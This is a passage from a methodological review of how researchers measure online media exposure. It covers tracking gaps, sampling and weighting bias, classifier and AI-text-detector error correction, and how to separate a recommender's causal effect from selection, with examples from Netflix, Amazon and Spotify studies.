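Using survey answers to fill in the missing amounts is riskier. Jürgens, Stark and Magin (2019) found that people who were willing to share tracking data from their phones misreported their media use differently than other people did. A correction based on the fully tracked participants may therefore be wrong for everyone else.

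Some records contain too much, because people share devices. In a 2017 study that Bosch and Revilla cite, people shared 60% of desktop computers, 40% of laptops and tablets, and 9% of smartphones to some degree. An extension on a family desktop may record a teenager's feed as her father's. Tracking phones would reduce this problem as well as supply the missing phone data.

### Recording the phone as well

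Software that takes regular screenshots can record what appears on a phone in any app. Muise and colleagues used this approach, called Screenomics, in the study that found so many five-second glimpses of political content. Their 115 participants supplied 4.9 million screenshots, covering nearly 7,000 hours of use.

A tracker limited to news apps would have missed most of the political content participants saw. Political content took up 1.68% of the average participant's screen time, and news apps took up 1.13%, but only 9% of the political content came through a news app. The person who spent the largest share of screen time on politics saw none of it in a news app, so a study that used news apps to measure political exposure would have given that person a score of zero.

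Screenshots are the best available tool for finding out where on a phone people come across something, but they have gaps. This study covered only phones, so it would have missed Tom's laptop. The researchers identified political content from the text in each image, so they would have missed a podcast about an election that played behind a blank screen. Screenshots also capture private messages and bank balances, which probably makes more people refuse to take part. The sample of 115 people is too small for estimates of anything that only a small minority sees.

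The National Internet Observatory, which a team at Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation, tries to record the same people on both computers and phones. Its participants are adults living in the United States, some paid panellists and some volunteers, and the study has no planned end date. They install a browser extension on their computers, and apps and a virtual private network (VPN) on their phones. The extension works in Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, but not in Firefox or Safari. By January 2026 it also recorded use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, and of Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in a chat.

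A VPN routes all the phone's traffic through a server the researchers choose. Most apps encrypt their traffic, so the researchers can usually see which services the phone contacted and when, but not which posts appeared. The Observatory also collects copies of material from some of the apps people use. Even so, a phone record is likely to be less detailed than a copy of a web page, and researchers will have to allow for that when they compare the two.

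Recording both devices is the only one of these remedies that observes phone use directly instead of estimating it. But each additional installation gives people another chance to refuse. If 16% of eligible people install an extension and half of those also accept a phone app, 8% remain, and they are likely to be even less typical than the 16%.

### Behaviour that changes because of the recording

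Sen and colleagues point out that platform records usually have an advantage over surveys, because people who don't know that researchers are watching have no reason to behave differently. A study that asks for consent and installs an extension loses much of that advantage. *Exposed* (2025), a study of how many companies track people across the web, acknowledges that participants who know about the monitoring may avoid some sites, which would make its estimates too low. The concern is reasonable, but the study did not measure the effect.

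Researchers could test whether people browse differently once they are recorded by looking at records from before the study. The consent form in *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's share of the search market, told participants that the extension would collect some kinds of data for the year before they installed it, and then check for updates every two weeks. If visits to gossip sites fell in the week each person installed the extension, and people joined on many different dates, the recording would be a more likely cause than a change in the news. The test could miss some changes, though, because people can delete parts of their history before they join.

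Participants who don't want researchers to see a visit can either skip it or make it elsewhere. If a participant stops reading gossip, the study has changed what she sees. If she reads it on her phone instead, she sees the same things as before, but on a device the study doesn't track. Both cases look the same in the browser extension's data, so researchers would have to ask her in a survey which one happened.

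Researchers can more easily detect when participants hide their browsing by openly allowing them to do so, as Ramirez and colleagues did with their labelled private mode. The National Internet Observatory has also added a way for participants to pause collection.

### Rare exposure in small samples

Even a perfectly tracked sample can give badly unstable results if the content is rare and a few people see most of it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a study of behaviour, shows how severe this can be. The researchers combined donated ChatGPT histories from 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 paid study submissions, and found that the workers had help from ChatGPT in 7,100 of them, or 1.00%.

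Twenty-one of the 408 workers, about 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. If the 712,930 submissions were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.02 percentage points. But the result depends heavily on which workers took part, so the number of workers matters far more than the number of submissions. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of workers from their data, keeping each worker's submissions together, and recalculated the rate each time. This gave a range of 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide as if submissions were independent.

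The same arithmetic applies to feeds. Suppose that everyone sees 1,000 posts a week, that 1% of those posts are extremist, and that, as on Prolific, 5% of people account for 64% of the total, here the extremist posts seen. Heavy viewers then see 128 extremist posts each, and everyone else sees about four. A study with 40 randomly chosen volunteers would include two heavy viewers on average, but it could easily include none or four.

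| Heavy viewers among the 40 | Chance | Estimated extremist share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 28% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 19% | 1.3% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 1.6% or more |

Two honest teams using the same method could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of four. A larger sample reduces this instability, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if heavy viewers are less willing to take part. If they are half as likely as other people to join, the estimate settles at about 0.7% however many people the researchers recruit.

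### Whether donors resemble the people who refuse

To judge that kind of bias, researchers need data on the people who refused, which they rarely have. In the winter of 2026, however, 767 people gave Sehgal and colleagues their complete ChatGPT histories for another study. That summer, the team asked the same people for their Prolific records, which 425 uploaded and 342 did not. Because the team already had everyone's chats, it could compare how the two groups had actually used ChatGPT.

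Donors and non-donors were similar. The median donor had 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and the median non-donor 0.259, and both groups had a median of 1.18 messages a day. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small, and none was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

This is useful evidence that people who decline a second request are much like those who accept it, but weak evidence about people who refuse to donate at all, because all 342 non-donors had already handed over their entire chat history. Only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the first study (27%) finished it and donated. The other 2,117 include the people most likely to object to sharing their data, and nobody knows what their histories contain. The study was also open only to experienced Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week.

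Older people were underrepresented among the donors. Those 55 or older made up 17.4% of the 2,500 Prolific workers the team surveyed, but only 7.6% of the 408 donors whose records the researchers could use.

The comparison also measured people's overall ChatGPT use, while the study was about how often they used it to answer paid surveys. Someone who did that regularly would have a particular reason to withhold their Prolific records, but might still send an average number of messages. The team didn't explain in the invitation why it had chosen the recipients, which may have made them less likely to worry about this, though it mentioned in the consent form that it might link their answers to earlier research records.

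The usual remedy for unrepresentative donors is weighting, which gives more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Suppose half the population is over 50 but only 20% of the volunteers are. Political posts make up 25% of the older volunteers' feeds and 10% of the younger ones'. The unweighted average across volunteers is 13%, while weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 17.5%.

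The weighted figure is better only if older volunteers resemble other older people. If political posts make up just 15% of what older people who refused see, and 10% of what younger people who refused see, the true average is close to 12.5% and weighting has made the estimate worse. Weighting also makes estimates of rare exposure less stable. In this example each older volunteer counts four times as much as a younger one, so in a sample of 40, a single heavy viewer among the eight older people could dominate the result.

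Weights work better when researchers know more than the age and sex of the people who refused. *Non-participation in smartphone data collection using research apps* (Keusch, 2022) describes how researchers invited 4,293 Android owners from a long-running German panel survey to install a tracking app. Because the researchers had earlier survey answers from those who declined, they could compare them with participants at every stage. Researchers could also use such panels to ask in advance about political interest, device use and attitudes to privacy, which are more likely than age to explain both who refuses and what they see.

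Weighting is a poor way to correct for missing phone data, even with detailed background information. It changes how much each person counts, but can't restore the posts that Tom saw on his phone. Giving extra weight to the minority of participants whose devices are all tracked may not solve the problem either. Undercoverage depends mainly on the number and type of devices people own, so that minority probably includes many people with only one or two devices, whose reading habits may be unlike Tom's.

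## Sorting the recorded content into categories

A recorded feed or results page is a list of links and texts. Before researchers can say that 2% of it was unreliable news, they have to decide which items are news and which of those are unreliable. They can't read everything, since Robertson and colleagues collected 227,659 pages of Google results in 2020 alone. Instead, they check each link's site against a list of classified sites, or use software to label each item.

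### Lists of sites

Robertson and colleagues reduced each link to its domain, such as bbc.com, and kept the domains that appeared in any of four lists of news sites. To identify the unreliable ones, they combined two more lists, one that other academics had compiled by reviewing sites' editorial practices and one from NewsGuard, an organisation whose journalists rate sites on nine criteria.

For the average participant, 2.05% of Google results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020 had at least one link to an unreliable news site. These percentages overstate the share of links that led to such sites. If every page has ten links and two pages in 100 each have one unreliable link, the figure is 2% of pages but 0.2% of links.

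A list of rated sites gives every page on a site the same label, so an accurate weather report on an unreliable site counts as unreliable news, and a false story in a good newspaper does not. It also misses sites that appeared after it was compiled, and it can't sensibly rate a site such as YouTube, where anyone can publish. News portals are a similar problem because they carry stories from many outlets. In the German study by Ulloa and colleagues, 31.3% of visits to news articles were to one portal, msn.com. Most posts in a Facebook feed contain no outside link, so there is no site to look up.

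### Scores based on who shares a site

Robertson and colleagues measured how partisan a site is using scores from −1 to 1 that reflect which party's supporters shared its links on Twitter. The New York Times scores −0.260, Fox News 0.608 and Breitbart 0.742. The usual formula takes the proportion of Republicans who shared the site, subtracts the proportion of Democrats who did, and divides by the sum of the two. By that formula, Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to share the Times, while Republicans were about four times as likely as Democrats to share Fox News and nearly seven times as likely to share Breitbart.

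A score of 0 means that Democrats and Republicans shared a site equally, which doesn't make its coverage neutral. Well-known national outlets tend to score slightly below 0, so a results page full of them gets a negative score even if nothing on it leans left. The scores are better suited to comparing people, as the study does with strong Democrats and strong Republicans, than to judging one person's results.

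Partisanship scores based on who shares a site's articles describe the sharers, who may differ from the site's readers. A Democrat who shares a Breitbart article to mock it moves Breitbart's score to the left. The scores also apply to whole sites, so someone who reads only the Times's recipes gets the same score as someone who reads only its opinion pages.

### Labels for individual items

Software that reads the text can put two articles from the same site in different categories. Gauthier and colleagues used such software to label about 268,000 posts from X by political leaning and to sort the accounts behind them into types such as news outlets and political activists. They checked the labels against human judgement and repeated the analysis with a different classifier.

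Many researchers now use a language model to sort recorded content. They write a definition of the category, send it to the model with each item and record the answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views went to posts that broke its rules. Labelling with the model cost less than a tenth as much as using human reviewers, and the decisions were of similar quality.

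Language models make different mistakes than lists do. A model may flag a post that quotes a false claim in order to rebut it, take a joke literally, or be unable to judge a claim about an event more recent than its training data. When Pinterest's experts reviewed posts that the model had wrongly flagged, they mostly found borderline cases. That is reassuring for a company tracking whether its users' experience is getting worse, but a researcher who reports a percentage still has to decide how to classify those cases.

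### Why rare categories are easy to overcount

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of unreliable items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of reliable items that it does not flag. Suppose volunteers' browsers record 100,000 items, 1% of which are unreliable, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
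| Unreliable | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reliable | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,870 | 96,130 | 100,000 |

If 1,000 of 100,000 items are unreliable, a classifier that catches 90% of the unreliable items and wrongly flags 3% of the reliable ones will flag 3,870 items, almost four times the true number. Only 900 of the flagged items (23%) are unreliable, because there are 99 times as many reliable items as unreliable ones to begin with. The problem is worse when the content is rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes roughly half of all flagged items mistakes.

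Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share is the sensitivity multiplied by the true share, plus the false positive rate (100% minus the specificity) multiplied by the rest. Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

(3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 0.87% ÷ 87% = 1%

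The correction recovers the total but doesn't identify which 900 of the flagged items are unreliable. Small errors in the specificity also change its result a lot. A team that estimated the specificity from 1,000 reliable items could easily be wrong by a percentage point. Using 98% instead of 97% gives a true share of 2.1%, and using 96% gives a negative share, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters much less, since using 80% instead of 90% gives 1.1%.

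The test items also need to resemble the study's data. Pinterest estimates its error rates from posts sampled the same way as the posts it measures, because a more convenient test set may contain easier cases or give too little weight to posts that many people saw.

Even an accurate correction of the overall share for classifier errors can leave a false difference between groups. Suppose 1% of the items that younger volunteers see are unreliable, and the same share for older volunteers. But the older volunteers see more posts about health remedies, which the classifier often misjudges, so its specificity is 97% for the young and 94% for the old. It then flags 3.9% of what younger people see and 6.8% of what older people see, a difference due entirely to the classifier's errors.

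*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this point about language models in general. Because models make different mistakes, the choice of model can change the answer to a research question. Repeating an analysis with a second model, as Gauthier and colleagues did with a second classifier, can reveal such differences, but both models may make the same mistake.

A better safeguard is for people to label some of the items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several methods that use these human labels to correct estimates based on machine labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that one of them, design-based supervised learning, works no matter how biased the model is, as long as researchers know each item's chance of being selected for human labelling and no item's chance is close to zero.

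When the content of interest is rare, the choice of which items people label affects how precise the estimate is. If they label 2,000 randomly chosen items out of the 100,000, they will find about 20 unreliable ones, which gives an estimate of 1% with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. If they instead label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged items and weight the two results by group size, the margin falls to roughly 0.2 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where they would expect to find only one unreliable item.

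### Capturing a page or downloading it later

The quality of an item-level label depends on the text it is based on. Researchers who have only a list of web addresses, as in most commercial panels, usually download the pages afterwards. Ulloa and colleagues tested this practice in Germany in 2023. A browser extension saved each news page as the participant saw it and sent the copy to a server when the participant left the page. The server immediately downloaded the page again from the same address, using one of two common programs chosen at random. The comparison covered 34,108 visits to news articles by 412 people.

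For each pair of texts, the researchers removed menus and adverts and counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, as a percentage of the longer text's length. Identical texts score 0%, and an empty download scores 100%. The average was 33.8% in the study's summer wave and 45.4% in its autumn wave. Most pairs were either almost identical or almost completely different, so the average mainly reflects failed downloads, and journalists rewrote few of the articles.

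Waiting longer to download increased the difference only slightly. For visits in the last 30 days of the autumn wave, the difference was 46.6% for the immediate download, 52.1% for one made 30 days later and 53.1% for one made after 90 days. Repeated downloading may itself have caused some of the losses, because Der Spiegel's site blocked one of the two programs between the waves.

The losses distorted the estimates of what people read. A classifier sorted both sets of texts by topic and found 78% more articles on domestic commerce in the captured pages than in the downloaded ones. It put nearly five times as many downloaded pages as captured ones in the category for texts with no clear topic. Among articles it classified with more confidence, the downloads contained 31% more on technology. The researchers examined 100 of the worst mismatches, and 73 were paywalls or login pages, which the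 classifier probably labeled as technology news because they contained "username" and "password".

Losses also varied by outlet. They were smallest for commercial broadcasters and hyperpartisan sites, which want as many readers as possible, and larger for established newspapers, which often charge for access. If 80 of a person's 100 articles come from newspapers and 20 from hyperpartisan sites, and the download loses 40% of the newspaper articles and 5% of the others, the researcher is left with 48 newspaper articles and 19 hyperpartisan ones. The hyperpartisan share then appears to be 28% instead of 20%.

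Ulloa and colleagues couldn't remove the distortion by accepting only the classifier's confident labels or by dropping the two most affected sites. Dropping the three most affected topics did work, but they could identify those topics only because they had the captured pages. Getting past a paywall later is also risky, because the paywall may have stopped the participant too. The study covered only desktop browsers in Germany, but later downloads of homepages would probably be less accurate, because news articles change less than most pages.

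A site-level list needs only the address, so none of this affects it. Addresses can also reveal an article's topic, because news sites often include a section name such as "politics" in them. The researchers could assign a specific topic to about 75% of the articles this way.

### Text written by AI

Researchers can't identify AI-generated text from a list of sites, because people publish it on almost every kind of site. They rely instead on detectors, programs that use patterns in the wording to estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Researchers' results can differ widely even when they use the same data and detector.

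*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 10,000 English-language pages from the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A detector called Open Pangram found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages in the samples had a date.

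Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, with a second detector for English text. They estimated that AI had written or edited text on 24% of all pages in August 2026 and on 33% of English-only pages. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and corrected for detector errors, whereas Bestvater and colleagues reported the share the detector had flagged. Together, these differences raised the estimate for English pages from 10% to 33%, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

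The corrected estimate deserves more weight, partly because of how the researchers measured false positives. Hardly any web pages contained AI text before 2022, so almost everything a detector flags in older pages is a mistake. Researchers who study feeds could measure false positives the same way, using posts from before 2022. Writing has changed since then, though, and Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their model change too.

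They also found that detectors are weakest on short texts, and that one detector caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Web pages have become longer, which makes AI text in them easier to detect, so uncorrected estimates of AI text would rise over time even if people's use of AI stayed constant.

Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' work, compared Open Pangram with the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96%. But because most pages are human-written, detectors flagging pages independently at the same rates would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. An average over many pages can still be reliable despite that much disagreement, but a judgment about one page or one participant's small set of pages is much less so.

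Both studies describe what is on the web, which may differ from what people see. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the sites most central to the web's network of links and on 27.5% of pages from the least central. If people spend most of their time on central sites, AI wrote less than 24% of what they read.

Pangram, the company behind the detector, has data closer to exposure. Its Chrome extension checks posts on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit as users scroll past them, and some users agreed to share the results. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company's July 2026 report covered 1,002,627 posts, of which the detector flagged 13.8%. It flagged longer posts more often on every site except Substack, as the percentages in The Decoder show:

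| Posts fully written by AI | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The overall 13.8% depends heavily on which sites these users visit. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts and 62% of the flagged ones. If it had supplied a tenth of the posts, the figure would have been about 10%. Pangram also left out posts under 50 words and counted each post once, however many users saw it, so the figure is a share of distinct longer posts, not of views.

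In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a lower bound because people who install a detector probably avoid AI-written posts. That is plausible for users who block accounts that post AI text, but others may have installed the detector because their feeds were already full of it.

Pangram estimates its false positive rate at 0.01%. Even if the true rate were 1%, fewer than 9,000 of the roughly 138,000 flagged posts would be mistakes. But errors could matter a great deal for replies on Reddit, where the detector judged 98.1% to be human-written. With a false positive rate of 1%, about half of the remaining 1.9% would be mistakes. The detector classed 23.9% of articles on X as fully AI-written and another 22.9% as a mixture, so the AI-written share is about a quarter or nearly half, depending on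 whether mixtures count.

Some sites label the AI text they produce, as Google does with its AI summaries, so researchers can count it without a detector. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI summary. Pew received the 2.5 million web addresses on 7 April, so it probably had to download the search pages afterwards, and Google may not have produced the same summaries again. Pew also notes that the data exclude apps, personalised feeds and pages that require a login, where Pangram's extension found its AI posts.

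A Rutgers University study is trying to measure AI text in feeds with recruited participants instead of a detector's own customers. Its extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*, scores posts of at least 250 characters on X and LinkedIn as they come into view and shows participants a badge with the result. The study is meant to measure both how many AI posts people see and how they engage with them, and the badge could change how they engage.

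## Why a record of exposure does not show what the algorithm caused

Suppose an extension recorded every post that appeared on Maria's phone and laptop, and every label was correct. Ten of the 25 posts, or 40%, were about politics. The record still wouldn't show how many of those ten she would have seen if the site had ranked its posts differently.

### The missing feed

Let a stand for the ranking the site used and a′ for some other ranking. Eᵢ(a) is what person i sees under ranking a, expressed as a number such as the political share. The effect of a relative to a′ on what that person sees is

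Eᵢ(a) − Eᵢ(a′)

and the browser records only Eᵢ(a).

Researchers can't work out Eᵢ(a′) just by reordering the available posts, because it also depends on how far Maria would have scrolled under the other ranking. Politics made up 15% of the 400 posts she could have seen, but a newest-first feed might not have been 15% political. The newest posts may differ from the average, and she might have stopped after ten of them or read on to a hundred. The 25-point gap between that 15% and the share she actually saw may therefore not be the recommender's effect.

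What a person sees also depends on other people's feeds, because those feeds affect which posts get reposted. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulated a newest-first feed for everyone in its data on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. In every simulated month, users' retweets spread across more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different groups of outlets overlapped more. An experiment on a few thousand scattered volunteers can't detect that kind of change. But the simulation takes the politicians' posts as given, so it can't show whether politicians would have posted differently under a newest-first feed.

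### The selection term

The same problem arises with effects on what people do or believe. Let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome for person i with a highly political feed, and Yᵢ(0) that person's outcome with a feed that has hardly any politics. Researchers observe only the outcome under the feed the person had.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 volunteers with highly political feeds signed a petition last month, compared with 10 of 100 volunteers whose feeds had little politics. Imagine we also knew that 32 of the first hundred would have signed without the political posts. Then:

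raw difference = effect on people with political feeds + selection term

40% − 10% = (40% − 32%) + (32% − 10%)

30 points = 8 points + 22 points

The 32% cancels out, so the raw difference would be 30 points even if that figure were different. The data show that 40% of the first group signed and 10% of the second, but not how many of the first group would have signed anyway. The feed caused the whole difference if 10% would have, and none of it if 40% would have. Google's AI Overviews raise the same difficulty, since they appear for some searches and not others. People who click less when they see one may have asked questions that a sentence can answer, and so might have clicked less without it.

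A company can estimate the missing percentage if its software varies recommendations partly at random, as Netflix's does. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American Netflix users in early 2025. They compared how likely people were to watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, because Netflix recommends titles to people already more likely to watch them. The effect a recommendation would have on an average user accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% arose because the people Netflix chose respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average user would.

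In the model, a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching a title. If that chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the percentages imply that of every 1,000 users chosen to receive the recommendation, about 16 would watch the title without it and about 30 would watch after seeing it. Comparing 30 with 1 would suggest that the recommendation added 29 viewers, when it added about 14.

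The split depends on the assumption that, once the model accounts for the information Netflix's system uses about each person and title, only chance determines what the system recommends. The team checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly made some categories of title more prominent. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. Researchers with browser records couldn't do the same calculation, because they don't have the information Netflix's system uses.

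### The effect depends on the baseline

The choice of a′ can greatly change the effect, yet people often speak of "the effect of the algorithm" without naming a′. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with three others: random titles, the same popular titles for everyone, and matrix factorization, an older method that predicts tastes from patterns in who watched what. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose baseline was a frozen version of the recommender. From February to April 2025, Netflix stopped updating the recommender for some of 8.5 million subscribers, chosen at random, while the others received each improvement as the company released it.

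| Netflix's recommender compared with | Days with at least one play under the alternative |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 16% fewer |
| Popular titles, the same for everyone | 12% fewer |
| Matrix factorization | 4% fewer |
| The same recommender, frozen for 60 days | 0.2% fewer |

Aridor and colleagues also give a much larger figure, attributing about 80% of viewing hours to recommendations. That figure doesn't account for what people would otherwise have watched. The simulations suggest that with random titles on the homepage, people would still watch something on most of the days when they watch now. Zielnicki and colleagues think their simulated losses are probably too small, since people would come to trust bad recommendations less. None of the four baselines removes recommendations entirely, and a Netflix without them would still need some design, such as an alphabetical list or a bare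 search box.

The baseline can even reverse the direction of an effect. Whether Netflix's recommender spreads viewing across more titles or concentrates it on fewer depends on what it is compared with. Zielnicki and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each title's share of viewing and adding up the results. Viewing would be 42.5% more concentrated than under Netflix's recommender if everyone saw the same popular titles, and 37.5% more with matrix factorization, but 2.5% less with random titles.

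For social media feeds, the usual baseline is newest first. Twitter kept a randomly chosen group of nearly 2 million daily users on such a feed, and the company's researchers used that group as the comparison in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Newest first is easy to understand but not neutral, because it favours accounts that post often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in users' engagement-based feeds minus the number in their newest-first feeds. By that measure, the algorithm appears to suppress a spammer who posts every five minutes. *Lecture II* (2024), on justice in the distribution of attention, argues more generally that the word "amplification" presupposes a baseline and that it is hard to say what this should be.

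Researchers must also decide whether to subtract the baseline or divide by it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, does both, calling the difference "algorithmic lift" and the quotient the "amplification ratio". If a ranking raises unreliable news from 1 post in 100 to 3 and sport from 20 to 30, unreliable news has the higher ratio (3 against 1.5) but sport has the higher lift (10 posts against 2), so an accurate report of only one measure could mislead readers.

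*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) uses people's own preferences as the baseline instead of an alternative ranking. In its simulation, a recommender counts as amplifying a topic if people who get little value from the topic systematically consume it. This definition is closer to what critics of recommenders worry about, but it requires a measure of what people value that doesn't come from their clicks.

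### The Amazon study

The classic demonstration that recommenders get credit for things people would have done anyway used client-side data. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, analyzed logs from the Bing Toolbar, an Internet Explorer add-on whose users had agreed to share their browsing history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, 2.1 million of these users made 23.4 million visits to the pages of 1.38 million Amazon products. Amazon's page addresses included a code for the type of link clicked, so the researchers could separate recommendation clicks from searches and other visits. About 30% of the visits came through recommendations.

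Suppose someone goes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended winter hat and clicks on it. If we simply count clicks, we attribute the visit to the hat's page to the recommender. But someone buying winter clothes might have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this *correlated demand*. It is hard to avoid because Amazon filled "Customers who bought this also bought" with products that the same people wanted. The researchers therefore divided recommendation clicks into causal clicks, which led to visits that would not otherwise have happened, and convenience clicks, which only saved the person a search.

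To estimate the causal clicks, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while interest in the recommended products stayed the same. The extra visitors then supply the test:

causal click rate = change in recommendation clicks ÷ change in visits to the product

Suppose a page for gloves recommends a hat. The page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of them lead to a click on the hat. One day a popular website mentions the gloves. Visits rise to 600 and clicks on the hat to 27, while the number of people who reach the hat by searching doesn't change. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. On an ordinary day, the recommendation therefore causes at most 3 of the 12 clicks, and at least 9 come from people who would have reached the hat anyway.

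A jump counted only if visits came from at least ten people and reached at least five times each of the product's median for the nine months, the previous day's number and the previous week's average. The researchers found 4,774 jumps for 4,126 products. They then dropped a product's jump if direct visits to any of its recommended products had varied by more than 30% of the size of the jump during the preceding week, which left 4,314.

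The causal click rate was about 3%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. For ebooks and toys, a simple count gave a click rate above 15%, while the causal rate was 5% or lower.

### Testing its assumptions

The method works only if interest in the recommended product stays constant while traffic to the page recommending it jumps. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on *The Colbert Report* in 2013, for example, some viewers may have wanted his older books as well. Checking direct visits to the recommended product should catch most such cases. It could miss people who want both products and click the recommendation instead of searching, because they never visit the recommended product directly. That error would make the causal click rate too high, so the true share of convenience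 clicks would be above 75%.

A more serious problem is that the 3% in the example describes visitors who arrived because of the jump, while the 12% describes ordinary visitors. If people who follow a link from a popular website are merely curious, they may ignore a recommendation that would have led an ordinary shopper to a hat she would not otherwise have found. Some of the nine "convenience" clicks would then be causal, and the 75% would be too high. The researchers compared the two groups and found that visitors during jumps were, if anything, more likely to have a strong interest in that category of product. This makes it less likely that they were merely curious, though an interest in a category as broad as books is weak evidence of interest in one author.

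Discounts could have had a similar effect, since bargain hunters may ignore full-price recommendations. The researchers looked up the price histories of 30 of the products and saw no noticeable change on the day of the jump. Their results changed little when they left out visits from deal websites, and not significantly when they left out jumps during the Christmas shopping season.

The same team later dropped the requirement for a sudden jump. In *Split-door criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) searched the same logs for 15-day periods in which visits to a product and direct visits to one it recommended rose and fell independently, and found more than 7,000. The causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from simply counting clicks. Between 50% and 80% of recommendation clicks would have happened anyway, depending on the product category, so the earlier 75% estimate was not a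 result of how they had chosen the jumps. But the second method also assumes that people who want a product will sometimes reach it directly, so both results could be wrong for the same reason.

If recommendations produced 30% of visits and caused a quarter of those, the recommender would have caused about 8% of traffic. Experiments give better evidence of a recommender's effect. In a 2012 experiment, which Sharma and colleagues cite, a Latin American shopping site randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%.

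The 75% applies to one Amazon list from more than a decade ago, which was the same for every visitor to a page. Spotify has recently studied the same question by withholding a small fraction of recommendations at random. In *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) used the results to predict who would play something without a recommendation. They couldn't simply subtract one group from the other, because Spotify credits a recommendation with a play only if it follows within minutes or hours, but allows two days for a person to find the same music unprompted. Researchers with browser data would have a similar problem if they compared follows within a minute of a Google search with visits that people made in their own time.

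The team stopped recommending items to people whom the model expected to find them anyway. In a test on millions of users, recommendations fell by 7.1%, and people spent about as long with the recommended content as before (the estimated 0.37% drop could have been chance). The result shows that at least some of the recommendations were unnecessary. It doesn't show that the other 93% were necessary, as the team infers, because the team set the cut-off to reach a target reduction, and a stricter one might have removed more recommendations without much loss. The 7.1% also can't be compared directly with Amazon's 75%, which is a share of clicks, because most recommendations that appear on a screen get no click.

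Platforms could let outside researchers make such estimates by recording what else the software might have shown. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging one alternative for each item shown, along with the relative probability of the two. Researchers could then estimate, for example, the effect of showing people more political posts. If the platform's political posts also tend to be angrier, the estimate would include the effect of the anger.

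### Choices that train the recommender

The notation so far treats people's preferences as fixed before the ranking begins, but people's choices also train the recommender. *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool, calls it "algorithmic confounding" when a recommender learns from behaviour that its earlier recommendations influenced.

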